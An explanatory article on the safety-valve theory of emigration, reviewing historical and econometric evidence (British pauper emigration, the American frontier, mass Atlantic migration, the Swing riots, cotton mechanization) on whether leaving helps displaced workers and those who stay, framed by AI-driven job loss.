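# Emigration as a safety valve for displaced workers, and its limits when AI reaches every country at once

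## What does it mean to call emigration a safety valve?

The safety-valve theory of emigration holds that people who leave a place relieve unemployment, low pay or unrest among those who stay. The name comes from the valve on a steam boiler that opens when the pressure gets dangerously high. British politicians made this argument in the 1820s for sending paupers to Canada, and American land reformers made it in the 1840s for settling city labourers on the prairie. Economic historians have since measured some of the effects that both groups assumed. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in the theory because it can do a growing share of paid work, and people who lose their livelihoods have long moved to where labour is scarce.

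The safety-valve theory combines three claims. The first is that leavers end up earning or owning more than they would have at home. The second is that stayers, the workers who remain in the origin (the place people leave), should have higher pay or better chances of work because they have fewer rivals for the same jobs. The third, a political claim, is that discontented people who can go elsewhere do not riot, strike or vote for radicals at home. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. For example, an emigrant can prosper in Ontario while wages in the home village stay the same because a neighbour's son has taken the vacated job.

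Economists call workers displaced when they lose work or earnings because a machine, a program or a cheaper import has replaced their labour. Moving helps these workers only if there is still demand for their labour somewhere else. That depends largely on whether the shock is local, meaning that demand for labour falls in the origin but not in the destination, or common, meaning that it falls in both at about the same time. For example, a crop blight in one county is a local shock, while a world depression is a common one. AI could be either, depending on how fast and how evenly it spreads.

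### Paupers, Canada and the vacuum

Robert Wilmot-Horton, a junior minister, was the chief British advocate of emigration at public expense. *Robert Wilmot Horton and Liberal Toryism* (Lamont, 2015) examines his career. In 1823 the government ran a small trial, sending people from the south of Ireland to Upper Canada, now southern Ontario. When Wilmot-Horton asked the House of Commons for a select committee on emigration in 1826, he told members that 268 men, women and children had gone, at £22 a head, and had passed from misery to comfort (Hansard, 14 March 1826). This was the simplest form of the claim that emigration helps those who leave. It rested on his word, and nobody had compared the settlers with similar families who stayed in Ireland.

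The committee's witnesses said more about the places emigrants would leave. A farmer and overseer of the poor from Great Horwood in Buckinghamshire estimated that his district had a third more labourers than could find regular work, and said the parish was supporting the surplus. He proposed borrowing against the poor rates, the local tax that paid for relief, to fund emigrants' passages. Supporters of emigration also cited a delegate who spoke for eleven thousand Glasgow weavers. In 1830 Wilmot-Horton presented a petition from Frome, a cloth town in Somerset. A third of its 14,000 parishioners drew relief regularly or occasionally, and Hansard records that able-bodied men could not find work. Emigration would have eased the burden on ratepayers immediately, whatever happened to wages.

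Thomas Malthus, the economist whose *Essay on the Principle of Population* first appeared in 1798, made the long-standing objection that emigration gives only temporary relief. In his theory, population tends to grow to the limit of its food supply. If some labourers leave, those who remain earn more, marry earlier and raise more children, and eventually the labour market is as crowded as before. Because of this objection, the committee opposed spending public money on removing emigrants until someone had found a way to prevent what Hansard reports as "the filling up of the vacuum produced by emigration".

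Malthus's objection is about how long relief lasts. Even if he was entirely right, a child born because wages rose does not compete for a man's job for about fifteen years. Migrants can fill a gap much faster than births can. Irish families were arriving in London in these same years, and the number that the Mendicity Society, a charity, assisted there rose from 1,990 in 1825 to 4,780 in 1827, according to Hansard's report of 24 June 1828. The objection also leaves out that births can raise later emigration. *What Drove the Mass Migrations from Europe in the Late Nineteenth Century?* (Hatton and Williamson, 1992) studied eleven European countries and found that high fertility and falling infant mortality raised emigration two decades later, when the children reached the age at which people move. That does not refute Malthus, since departures could still have encouraged births, but it means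 that a growing population in a country of emigrants does not prove the valve has failed.

Edward Gibbon Wakefield, who began publishing on colonies in 1829, proposed a plan that met the objection more directly. Colonial governments would sell land instead of giving it away, at a price high enough that new arrivals had to work for wages for some years before buying a farm. The proceeds would pay for more passages, so the plan would need little from the British taxpayer. Wakefield wanted the passages to go to young couples, who would have their future children in the colonies and so leave less of a vacuum to fill in Britain. The land price would also keep labourers available for hire in the colonies, which would have none if everyone could have land at once. Government-assisted emigration to Australia developed when these ideas had most influence. *Administering emigration* (Ray, 2001) follows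 its administration from 1831 to 1855.

### The American frontier

In the United States, the outlet was inside the country. George Henry Evans founded a national land reform association in 1844 to demand free western farms for settlers, and Horace Greeley, editor of the *New York Tribune*, became its most effective convert. The reformers thought that European immigrants and people from New England's poor hill farms were crowding into the cities and holding down wages, and that free land would draw the surplus workers away. Greeley wrote in 1852 that the resulting movement could not fail to "stiffen wages" along the whole Atlantic side of the country, in a passage reprinted in the *History of Public Land Law Development*. Some people already in the West were less keen. The land dealer Cyrus Woodman expected free farms to bring people from the poorhouses of the East and Europe to settle among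 his neighbours. In 1862 Congress passed the Homestead Act, which offered settlers 160 acres each.

The historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that free land had worked in the past much as the reformers hoped it would. In *The Significance of the Frontier in American History* (1893), he started from the Census Office's announcement that the country no longer had a continuous frontier line, and argued that free land and westward settlement explained American development. In a later essay he called the free land a "gate of escape", open whenever capital pressed on labour in the East or politics grew oppressive. He added that men would not accept inferior wages while they could take such land. On this version few workers need to leave, because an employer who knows that they could go has to pay them more. Franklin Roosevelt and several of his allies were still citing the loss of the frontier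 as a reason for economic reform in the 1930s, as *Economic Validity of the Safety-Valve Doctrine* (1941) notes.

In the same decade, economists and historians began to ask whether eastern wage earners had gone west at all. *Migration to the Frontier in Mid-Nineteenth Century America* (Ferrie, 1997) reviews their work. Carter Goodrich and Sol Davison searched western newspapers for the names of migrants from a handful of New England cities, and concluded in 1935 and 1936 that urban labourers made up too small a part of the movement to detect. Murray Kane argued that labourers could not save enough for the journey and did not know how to farm. In 1941 Clarence Danhof worked out what it cost to start a farm. In 1855 a settler willing to accept a remote site in Minnesota, Kansas or Nebraska could still get good land for about $200, but the land needed breaking and fencing, and the family needed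 a house, tools, animals and food until the first harvest. Fred Shannon pointed out that many more people were moving from farms to cities than the other way, and in 1945 he published what he called a post-mortem on the theory.

Most scholars accepted the verdict, but Murphy and Zellner (1959), in *Sequential Growth, the Labor-Safety-Valve Doctrine and the Development of American Unionism*, and Ellen von Nardroff (1962) did not. They replied that the critics had looked for the wrong people. A Vermont farmer's son who settled in Iowa did not look for factory work in Boston, and a German family that went straight to Wisconsin did not stay in New York. Both moves reduced competition for jobs in the eastern cities, though neither the son nor the family had ever earned a wage there. As long as workers or goods could move between regions at all, the opening of the West must have kept eastern wages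 higher than they would otherwise have been, whoever the settlers were.

This argument is logically hard to fault, and Ferrie reports that it was largely accepted. But it gives only the direction of the effect, not the size. Estimating the size requires a comparison with eastern wages in a United States that had stopped at the Appalachians, which nobody can observe. Free land also attracted Europeans who might otherwise have stayed at home, and those who got no further than New York added to the crowding that Greeley wanted to relieve. These immigrants helped fill the vacuum left by people who moved west, as Malthus expected births to do.

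### Following the same men from one census to the next

Goodrich and Davison had said that the proper test would be to take the names of wage earners in one census and look for them in the next, but this was impractical in the 1930s. Ferrie later traced 4,938 males from the 1850 census to the 1860 census. He counted nearly everything west of 90 degrees longitude, a line that runs through western Illinois, as frontier. Townspeople were indeed underrepresented among the migrants, making up 24 per cent of those who went to the frontier and 33 per cent of the whole sample. Richard Steckel had found still fewer in an earlier linked sample, but he used established households and so missed most of the young. Only 3.7 per cent of the males in his sample were under 25, compared with 46 per cent in Ferrie's.

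The surprising result was that unskilled labourers from cities of 50,000 people or more were overrepresented among those who went west. Turner would have expected this, but the finding depends on thirteen men. In a regression over the whole sample, labourers overall were 2.9 percentage points less likely than others to move to the frontier, while labourers from towns of at least 10,000 were 2.7 points more likely to do so than Ferrie's comparison group of rural craftsmen and white-collar workers. These differences are not small, since only 7.7 per cent of the sample moved to the frontier.

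Ferrie estimates that moving raised real-estate wealth by 45 per cent over the decade, but people who move may differ from people who stay. To address this, Ferrie's fuller model uses distance from the frontier and an earlier move between states as instruments, meaning factors assumed to influence the decision to move but not to affect the growth of a man's wealth in any other way. That assumption is open to doubt, since land in Ohio may well have appreciated faster than land in Massachusetts. If it holds, the migrants would have done worse than average wherever they lived, and labourers from the larger towns gained more than other migrants did. Ferrie reads this as support for the safety valve, since the frontier was helping men near the bottom.

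The gains from going west may not have lasted. In a smaller comparison of eastern urban areas with six western states and territories, the share of men who went to the frontier fell from 9.3 per cent in the 1850s to 5.4 per cent in the 1860s. The average migrant's real-estate wealth rose by $650 in the earlier decade and fell by $596 in the later one. The reversal is only a hint, because there were just twenty migrants in the first group and sixteen in the second, and the Civil War came in between. Overall, the linked censuses soften Shannon's verdict without overturning it. Some poor city workers did go west and do well, but they were a minor part of the movement, and Ferrie's data cannot measure how their leaving affected the wages of those who stayed.

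### The Atlantic crossing

The period from about 1850 to 1914 is known as the age of mass migration. *The Economics of Mass Migration* (Williamson 1998) puts the number of Europeans who left for the New World in the half century or so before the First World War at almost 60 million. *International Migration in the Atlantic Economy 1850-1940* (Hatton and Ward 2018) gives 50 million for 1850 to 1940, about three fifths of them bound for the United States. These totals conflict, because the larger one covers the shorter period, so both are best taken as orders of magnitude. Many migrants also went back. Older estimates have 40 people leaving the United States for every 100 who arrived, and work on the Ellis Island records raises that to about 60 for the years 1900 to 1910.

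The effect on stayers depends on how many workers were missing from the origin country. Williamson estimates that migration after 1870 had made the New World's labour force 49 per cent larger by 1910, and that of the emigrant countries around the edge of Europe 22 per cent smaller. These figures too are counterfactual, and they depend on an assumption about the children the emigrants would have raised at home. Still, if the claim about stayers is true, a loss of more than a fifth of the workforce should be visible in wages.

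The main incentive to cross was the wage gap, the difference between what a worker earns in the destination and in the origin. A high wage is no use to someone who cannot find a job, so the models that Hatton and Ward describe multiply the wage in each place by the chance of employment there. In its barest form, a worker moves if

p(d) × w(d) − p(o) × w(o) > c

where w is the wage, p the probability of having work, c the cost of moving, and d and o stand for destination and origin. A local shock lowers the second product and leaves the first alone, so the gain from moving grows. A common shock lowers both, and the gain may shrink even as the need to escape becomes more pressing. In practice hard times abroad weighed heavily. Year-to-year swings in emigration followed business conditions in the destination more closely than conditions at home.

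The cost term explains why emigration did not rise in proportion to hardship at home, contrary to the boiler metaphor. Williamson observes that the poorest workers in the poorest regions of the poorest countries did not move, although they had the most to gain. Emigration usually rose while a country was getting richer, because better wages at home and money from relatives abroad paid for the tickets, and fell only later, when the wage gap had narrowed. Keeling (2007), reviewing a later book by Hatton and Williamson, doubts that the fare was so decisive. Immigration to the United States peaked relative to population in the early 1850s, before steamships carried many of the passengers. Keeling suggests that fear of the risks also held people back, which would likewise weaken the link between hardship and emigration.

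### What a border adds

The frontier studies concern people who never left their own country, but they count as evidence on emigration because the mechanism is the same. Labour leaves a place where it is plentiful for one where it is scarce, and the stayers' pay may respond. *The History of American Labor Market Institutions and Outcomes* describes the European settlement of the continent as essentially a labour-market movement, one that also drove the native population off the "free" land. Moves within a country are in one respect the better test, because a displaced worker needs no permit, new language or sea voyage to reach the next state. If such workers mostly stay put even then, opening a border will not do much for them. But even proof that internal moves help displaced workers would not show that another country will let them in.

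A border raises the cost of moving and makes the result less certain. Mainly, though, it lets the destination's government refuse entry. Woodman could complain about the eastern poor, but Iowa could not keep out a labourer from Boston. National governments did exclude people, even in the period historians remember for free movement. The United States tightly limited Chinese arrivals in 1882 and Japanese arrivals in 1907, and in 1921 it set numerical quotas for Europeans. The following year, immigration from the countries under the quota fell by two thirds, according to Hatton and Ward.

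## How much did emigration raise the pay of those who stayed?

Economic historians have mostly used models of labour demand to estimate how emigration affected the pay of Europeans who stayed at home. The best-known estimates, from Taylor and Williamson's *Convergence in the age of mass migration* (1997), cover twelve countries in Europe and five in the New World.

### Two regions sharing one workforce

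The reasoning starts from a diagram of two regions, an origin and a destination, that share a fixed number of workers. The width of the diagram represents the whole workforce. Any point along the bottom divides the workers between the regions, with the distance to the left edge showing employment in the origin and the distance to the right edge showing employment in the destination. Each region has a demand curve, which shows what employers would pay at each level of employment. Both curves fall as employment rises because land and capital are fixed. Each extra worker has less of them to work with and so adds less output, just as the tenth man on a small farm adds less to the harvest than the second did.

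The curves cross at the division of workers that would make wages equal. In 1870 the Atlantic economy was a long way from that point, because Europe had far more workers relative to its land than America did. The vertical distance between the curves at the actual division was the wage gap. Each emigrant moves the division towards the crossing, which raises wages in the origin country, lowers them in the destination and narrows the gap.

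In an invented example, the origin has 70 workers earning 45 shillings a week and the destination has 30 earning 85. In each region, the wage falls by half a shilling for every worker added and rises by the same amount for every worker who leaves. When ten people emigrate, the wage rises to 50 shillings in the origin and falls to 80 in the destination. The ten movers gain 350 shillings a week between them, and the sixty workers who stayed gain 300. The origin's landowners and employers lose 325, because they pay more for the workers they keep and no longer profit from those who left. Among people who stayed in the origin, emigration mostly transfers income from owners to workers.

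According to Gomellini and Ó Gráda (2019), in *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Italy and Ireland*, southern Italian landowners and northern industrialists feared that emigration would push up wages, and they backed the laws of 1868 and 1873 that restricted departures.

The diagram leaves out births, which Malthus expected to replace the people who left. It also holds both demand curves fixed, although a slump on both sides of the ocean would shift them.

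### From departures to wages

To put numbers on the diagram, Taylor and Williamson use the formula

percentage change in wage = −((1 − θ) / σ) × μ × γ × M

M is cumulative net migration as a percentage of the population. It is negative for emigration, so the two minus signs cancel and the wage rises. γ is relative participation, the share of migrants who work divided by the share of the whole population who do. It is well above 1 because most migrants were young adults. μ is migrant quality, the productivity of a migrant worker compared with the average worker. Multiplying M by γ and μ converts people into effective workers.

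The remaining term converts the loss of workers into a change in wages. Labour's share, θ, is the part of national income that goes to workers. When θ is low, land and capital contribute more to production, and pay depends more on how much of them each worker has. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers can use land and capital in place of labour. If a farmer can easily buy a machine to do the work of the men who left, σ is high and those who remain gain little.

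If θ = 0.5, σ = 1, μ = 0.8 and γ = 1.65, and 20 per cent of the population leaves, the effective workforce falls by 0.8 × 1.65 × 20, or 26.4 per cent, and the wage rises by half of that, about 13 per cent. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and the exact rise for an outflow this large is nearer 17 per cent. For small outflows, each 1 per cent of the population that leaves raises pay by only about two thirds of 1 per cent. Emigration therefore has to be very large, or go on for decades, before those who stay would notice higher pay.

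This calculation assumes that capital stays behind. But with a quarter of the workers gone, each mill and warehouse has fewer workers and earns less, so its owner may prefer to invest abroad. Suppose capital leaves until its return recovers to its original level, and that capital earns 40 per cent of national income and land, which cannot leave, earns 10 per cent. The capital stock then shrinks by 22 per cent, and the stayers' wage rises by only 4.4 per cent. The wage now responds by a sixth of the loss of workers instead of a half, because the response depends on land's share divided by the combined share of land and labour, 0.1/0.6.

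Those who stay gain from emigration only if the emigrants leave behind something that cannot follow them, such as land. If production needed no land, capital would follow labour abroad in proportion, and those who stayed would gain nothing. Nineteenth-century Europe was a favourable case because so many people there lived off the land.

### Results for the Atlantic economy

According to published results reported in O'Rourke's *The Era of Free Migration* (2004), emigration between 1870 and 1910 raised real wages by 32 per cent in Ireland, where it cut the labour force by 45 per cent; by 28 per cent in Italy, where it cut the labour force by 39 per cent; and by 10 per cent in Norway, where it cut the labour force by 24 per cent. In Sweden, it cut the labour force by 20 per cent and raised wages by 7.5 per cent, according to another summary by O'Rourke that appears in Croaking Cassandra's *Immigration,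 convergence and history* (2015). Hatton and Ward report that wages in 1910 would have been 27 per cent higher in Argentina and 9 per cent higher in the United States if nobody had immigrated after 1870.

These percentages are easy to confuse because authors measure them from different starting points. A wage that emigration raised by 32 per cent would have been 24 per cent lower without it. In an earlier version of the estimates, Williamson (1996), in *Globalization, Convergence, and History*, estimated that without migration wages would have been 36 per cent lower in Ireland, 33 per cent lower in Italy and 12 per cent lower in Sweden, but 46 per cent higher in Argentina and 15 per cent higher in the United States. The effects in the later version are smaller by a third or more, so the modelling choices matter a good deal.

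Taylor and Williamson then estimated how much migration narrowed wage gaps between countries in the Atlantic economy. The dispersion of real wages across their 17 countries fell by 28 per cent between 1870 and 1910. They calculated that without migration it would have risen by 7 per cent. Migration therefore accounts for a difference of 35 percentage points, or 125 per cent of the actual fall. The share exceeds 100 per cent because other forces were widening the wage gaps, probably including rapid industrial growth in North America.

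If capital is free to move, the share of the convergence explained by migration drops to about 70 per cent. That estimate also depends on land's share of income. If land earned only a tenth of income everywhere, as in the example above, the wage effect in each country would shrink by two thirds, and a rough scaling suggests that migration would explain about 40 per cent of the convergence.

The mobile-capital figures are probably closer to the truth. Williamson calls the fixed-capital assumption "silly" and keeps it only as an upper bound. He also cites evidence that capital moved between countries at least as freely in the 1890s as in the 1980s, and European savings followed the emigrants to the New World.

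In Sweden, though, foreign capital was arriving while people were leaving. O'Rourke estimates that this capital raised Swedish wages by about 25 per cent. The larger of the estimates for emigration, from a separate model of the Swedish economy, is a 12 per cent gain, about half as much. Swedish wages rose from 42 to 82 per cent of the British level in the thirty years after 1870, so emigration can only have been a modest part of the catch-up.

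### Ireland in more detail

The formula treats each country as a single labour market. A general equilibrium model covers all of an economy's markets together, so farmers can switch from crops to cattle and trade can adjust when labour becomes scarce. Boyer, Hatton and O'Rourke (1994), in *The Impact of Emigration on Real Wages in Ireland, 1850-1914*, built one for the Irish economy of 1907–8, with farming, manufacturing and services. They then added the workers Ireland would have had if nobody had left since 1851.

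The number of workers Ireland would have had without emigration depends on births. If birth rates had stayed as recorded, the population without emigration would have been 9.8 million in 1911, more than double the actual number. But Irish counties that had lost more people to emigration also had higher fertility within marriage, which suggests that births replaced somewhat less than half of those who left. If births replaced half, the population without emigration would have been 6.5 million, about what it was in 1851. The table gives the results for both cases, as percentage differences from the actual Irish economy of 1907–8.

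| Ireland without emigration | Capital fixed, 6.5 million | Capital fixed, 9.8 million | Capital mobile, 6.5 million | Capital mobile, 9.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force | +49 | +123 | +49 | +123 |
| Farm wage | −16 | −29 | −6 | −11 |
| Non-farm wage | −19 | −34 | −6 | −11 |
| Income per head | −13 | −25 | −5 | −9 |
| Land rent | +50 | +120 | +39 | +96 |

Emigration raised the pay of non-farm labourers by 23 to 52 per cent if capital stayed where it was, and by 6 to 12 per cent if it was mobile. The estimates depend more on the assumption about capital than on the assumption about births. The bottom row again shows the transfer from owners to workers, since landlords would have collected far higher rents on a more crowded island without emigration.

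Irish non-farm wages grew by 1.6 per cent a year between 1858 and 1908. Without emigration, they would have grown by about 1.4 or 1.5 per cent a year if capital was mobile, and by 0.8 to 1.2 per cent if it was fixed. Williamson's 1996 article attributes a third to a half of the rise in Irish wages to emigration and presents this as a result for mobile capital, but in the chapter by Boyer and colleagues, only the fixed-capital version gives a share that large.

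Britain lost a smaller part of its workforce, and those who stayed gained less. *Mass Migration, Commodity Market Integration and Real Wage Convergence*, by Williamson, O'Rourke and Hatton, used similar models for Britain and the United States, and Boyer and colleagues cite results from it for the period from 1870 or 1871. Without emigration, the British unskilled urban wage would have been 12.2 per cent lower if capital was fixed in each country and 6.6 per cent lower if it could move. Without immigration, American wages would have been 34 per cent higher with fixed capital but only 9.2 per cent higher with mobile capital, because much of the capital that equipped American workers would have stayed in Europe.

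### Is the answer built into the model?

If labour demand curves slope downwards, taking workers away has to raise wages. Hatton and Ward point out that all these exercises assume that slope, so they cannot also test it. Taylor and Williamson did at least estimate how steep the curves were, using wages and workforces over four decades, and their figure was close to modern ones.

It is difficult to estimate how much emigration raised wages because low wages also cause emigration. Boyer and colleagues faced this problem with Irish farm wages between 1867 and 1913. In a simple regression, a higher male emigration rate appeared to lower pay slightly, since more people left when wages were poor. When they used earlier farm output as an instrument for emigration, the effect turned positive, but it was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

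They found a much stronger link with the size of the male population. A 1 per cent fall in that population went with a rise of about 3 per cent in farm wages relative to farm prices, roughly ten times the response in their own general equilibrium model. The regression also implies that wages would have fallen over time if the population had held steady, even though Irish farming was becoming more productive. They explain that the number of farm workers fell faster than the population, so the regression overstates how much wages rose for each person lost. Its estimate is believable for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

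The timing of wage growth provides some evidence that does not depend on a model. Italian wages began to catch up with British wages only in about 1900, when Italian emigration soared, and rose from 40 to 56 per cent of the British level by 1913. Italian industry was also growing in those years, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the rise was due to emigration.

Ireland is a cleaner case, because manufacturing's share of employment fell from 29 to 23 per cent while wages were catching up. Irish carpenters and fitters earned about 90 per cent of British pay throughout 1870 to 1913, but unskilled workers gained ground. Building labourers' pay rose from 58 per cent of the British wage in 1860 to 72 per cent in 1913, and farm labourers' pay rose from 61 to 75 per cent. This is what one would expect if emigration was reducing a surplus of unskilled labour.

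New Zealand is a less encouraging example. Between 1960 and 2015 the net outflow of its citizens passed 900,000, about a quarter of the average population, yet its wages fell further behind Australia's. Croaking Cassandra, a New Zealand economics blog, blames governments for bringing in more immigrants while citizens were leaving, which kept labour from becoming scarce. That may be right, but the widening wage gap was also a cause of the outflow, because New Zealanders were leaving for better pay in Australia.

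### Wages and income per head

Emigration raises income per head by less than it raises wages, because it removes a larger share of workers than of residents. In the worked example, output falls by 13 per cent and the population by 20 per cent, so output per head rises by about 7 per cent, half as much as the wage. If capital leaves as well, output falls by 22 per cent and output per head drops slightly, although owners who stay still earn income from their investments abroad. Taylor and Williamson likewise found that migration explained a much smaller share of the convergence in GDP per head than in wages. The wage matters more to a labourer's family, but the country has to support more children and old people for each remaining worker.

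O'Rourke reviews some older arguments that emigration made Ireland poorer. One was that other countries received adults whose upbringing Ireland had paid for. Another was that a shrinking population left Irish manufacturers with too small a home market to produce cheaply, so industry declined and still more people left. The second has some support, since Dunlop moved its bicycle business from Dublin to Coventry, apparently to be near its customers. But this effect would have had to be very strong to outweigh the upward pressure on wages from scarcer labour. Unskilled Irish wages rose faster than British ones, so the smaller home market at most slowed their growth.

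### Who left, and what the others learned

Countries with many emigrants have often worried about brain drain, the loss of their best people. In 1893 a royal commission on farm labour heard from Kanturk in County Cork that the "best, youngest, and most competent" labourers had emigrated and the old and immature had stayed. If that was true, the average worker left behind produced less, and low wages in Ireland did not necessarily mean low labour costs. O'Rourke also quotes an Irish employer, St George Johnston, who told an inquiry in 1881 that after he raised his men's pay so that they could eat properly, thirty of them did the work that had taken fifty. If he was right, the higher wages that emigration brought would have made those who stayed more productive. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

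Newer data support Johnston's side more than the commission's witness, at least for emigrants to the United States. Hatton and Ward conclude that these emigrants mostly had middling or low skills by the standards of their home countries. Norwegians who left had poorer fathers than those who stayed. Italian emigrants were shorter than the average Italian, a sign of harder childhoods. But those from the poorest provinces were taller than their neighbours, presumably because the very poorest could not afford the journey. Emigrants to Australia were more skilled than those to the United States, so the American findings may not hold everywhere.

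The chance of leaving may even have raised skills at home. A boy who might go to New York has more reason to learn to read, and if he stays in Sicily after all, Sicily gains a literate worker. Gomellini and Ó Gráda call this brain gain. Primary school enrolment in Sicily rose from 54.5 per thousand inhabitants in 1902 to 73.5 in 1907, as emigration surged. In 1911 the Italian economist Francesco Coletti attributed the rise to emigration and described fathers in America who wrote home to Calabria to insist that their children go to school. He reached this conclusion partly because he found no other explanation, which is weak proof. Still, letters and money from abroad probably helped change poor families' minds about school.

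### Watching particular workers leave

More recent studies can compare groups of workers who left in different numbers. Prachi Mishra, in *Emigration and Wages in Source Countries* (2007), used Mexican and American censuses from 1970 to 2000 and grouped Mexican workers by schooling and experience. When emigration reduced the number of workers in a group by 10 per cent, wages for those who stayed in Mexico rose by almost 4 per cent. This is close to what the historians assumed in the worked example above, where a 10 per cent loss of effective workers raises pay by 5 per cent. Mishra also found that Mexico as a whole lost slightly while income shifted substantially from owners to workers, much as in the two-region diagram.

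After Lithuania joined the European Union in 2004, about 9 per cent of its workforce left for western Europe. Benjamin Elsner, in *Does Emigration Benefit the Stayers?* (2013), estimates that each percentage point of emigration raised real wages by 0.67 per cent on average, though the effect was statistically significant only for men. Elsner's companion study, *Emigration and Wages* (2013), uses a model of labour demand and finds that emigration raised the pay of young workers by 6 per cent over five years but did not raise the pay of older ones. Most of the emigrants were young, and employers evidently did not treat older workers as substitutes for them.

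Comparing groups of workers shows whether one gained relative to another, but it cannot easily detect a change that affects all of them, such as firms investing less because the country has fewer workers. The Mexican and Lithuanian results are therefore good evidence that demand curves slope downwards, but weaker evidence of how emigration affects the general level of wages once capital has had time to move.

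Emigration from Poland slightly raised wages for workers with intermediate and high skills, but the least skilled gained nothing and may have lost a little. Dustmann, Frattini and Rosso, in *The Effect of Emigration from Poland on Polish Wages* (2015), estimated these effects using a labour force survey that asked households about members living abroad. Workers with intermediate skills had left in the largest proportions. A labourer is better off when other labourers leave, but he can be worse off when the electricians he works with leave. Emigration therefore helps a displaced worker who stays only if those who leave would have competed with him for the remaining jobs.

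## Did leaving help workers displaced by farm machines?

Emigration could help farm labourers who lose their work to machines, because most of them compete for the same jobs and those who stay would face fewer rivals. But employers can also use machines for those jobs, and the machines usually get cheaper. The most detailed evidence comes from threshing in England around 1830 and cotton picking in the United States after the Second World War. In both cases the workers mostly moved within their own country.

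### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husks. English labourers did it by hand in barns through the winter, when it supplied up to half of their income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought it in large numbers after 1810, when it became cheaper and more reliable. A machine driven by horses made each worker about five times as productive, and one driven by water about ten times. Women and boys could do much of the work that remained, so the men who lost their winter jobs did not get better ones. In August 1830 the Captain Swing riots broke out in Kent. They spread to 45 counties, and rioters attacked more than 500 threshing machines before the end of the year.

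Caprettini and Voth's *Rage against the Machines* (2020) compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. They located the machines from farm surveys and from newspaper advertisements for farms that had one. Riots occurred in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent of the others. For a much smaller set of parishes with unemployment figures from 1834, they report winter unemployment of 7.6 per cent where machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. These figures are probably the excess of winter over summer unemployment, since the paper's summary statistics put the average winter rate at 12.8 per cent and the average seasonal gap at 5.5 points. Either way, parishes with machines had more men out of work in the threshing season, and summer unemployment was no different.

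Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine, which would hide part of the link between machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used heavy clay soil as an instrument for the number of machines. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and English farmers preferred to grow it on lighter land. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines and half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Soil type did not predict unrest before 1830, which supports the assumption that it affected riots only through the machines. But the harvest of 1830 was poor, and that could also have contributed to riots in wheat districts.

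With the instrument, each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in a simple regression. The larger estimate is hard to take literally because it counts only advertised machines, and most were never advertised. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a machine had advertised any. If about one machine in nine was advertised, the estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots for each machine in use, which is still a strong effect.

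Caprettini and Voth's most direct evidence on the safety valve comes from splitting parishes into two halves by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half. They attribute the difference to migration, since a thresher who could find work in a mill town had less reason to riot. They call the result suggestive because their instrumental variable was too weak to use on half the sample.

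Nobody counted how many threshers left for the towns. Farmers near a mill town also had to compete with the mills for labour, so farm pay there may have been better before any machine arrived. That would fit Turner's argument that the chance to leave for the frontier protects even workers who stay. The parish data cannot separate the effect of this competition from that of actual departures, but under either explanation nearby demand for labour made the machines easier for workers to bear.

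### The mechanical cotton picker

In 1948 International Harvester began commercial production of a mechanical cotton picker. Until then, millions of people had picked the American crop by hand. Machines harvested 10 per cent of the crop by 1951 and 90 per cent about sixteen years later, according to *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008). Growers in the West bought the machines first, followed by growers along the lower Mississippi. The south-eastern states didn't reach 10 per cent until about 1960, but then reached 90 per cent in nine years.

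The order in which regions adopted mechanical cotton pickers largely followed costs. In *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, Grove and Heinicke (2003) estimated growers' expected harvest costs per pound of cotton fibre, including the cost of recruiting, housing and transporting pickers. In the west in 1949, picking cost an estimated 13.1 cents a pound by hand and 6.9 cents by machine, at 1960 prices. In the south-east, picking by hand was still slightly cheaper, at 10.7 cents against 11.1 by machine.

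These were also the years of the Great Migration, when about six million Black people left the South between 1910 and 1970, most of them after 1940. White southerners moved north in even larger numbers. Many observers thought machines had driven the farmworkers out. Mae Bertha Carter, who had worked on a cotton farm, remembered the arrival of mechanical pickers as "the time we was told to leave the farm". Many planters, however, remembered having to buy the machines because they were short of workers. In 1950 between 75 and 100 growers in South Carolina bought a mechanical picker in case they ran short of workers, but continued to have their crop picked by hand.

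### Pushed out or drawn away?

Economists have estimated how much of the decline in hand-picking happened because machines displaced workers and how much because better wages drew them away. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev, in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (1986), attributed 79 per cent to higher wages in manufacturing and 21 per cent to cheaper machine harvesting. Donald Holley repeated the estimate with different data in *The Second Great Emancipation* (2000) and attributed 60 per cent to wages and 40 per cent to machines. On these estimates, most pickers left for better-paid work, and machines took over the picking they had done.

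Grove and Heinicke objected that if factories had been drawing pickers away faster than growers could do without them, growers would have had to pay more. Instead, the real rate for picking fell by 31 per cent between 1949 and 1964, about twice as much as the real price of cotton did. Since employment fell along with pay, the demand for pickers must have been shrinking faster than the supply.

Pickers were paid per hundred pounds, so a picker who worked faster could have earned as much per hour as before. Picking may have become faster, because cotton yields rose by 81 per cent over the period and a heavier crop may be quicker to pick. But growers in the Mississippi Delta complained that picking was getting slower, and records from Arizona show only a slight improvement, according to *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization* (Heinicke and Grove, 2005). Faster picking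 seems unlikely to have made up for a rate cut of nearly a third.

To measure each cause, Grove and Heinicke estimated the supply of pickers and the demand for them in twelve states, year by year. The table shows the percentage of the average annual decline in hand-picked cotton that they attribute to each of three causes. The first two columns come from separate estimates of supply and demand. The third comes from a direct estimate of each cause's effect on the amount picked.

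| Cause of the decline | Yields affect demand and supply | Yields affect supply only | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper machine harvesting | 47 | 10 | 56 |
| Higher pay outside farming | 4 | 26 | −7 |
| Lower cotton prices | 3 | 4 | 9 |

The second column uses Peterson and Kislev's assumption that a heavier crop attracts more pickers but does not make growers want more of them. Its result is close to their 79 to 21 split between pay outside farming and machines, with pay accounting for nearly three quarters of the combined effect. But the two together explain only 36 per cent of the decline, and the split does not show how much of the decline has some other cause.

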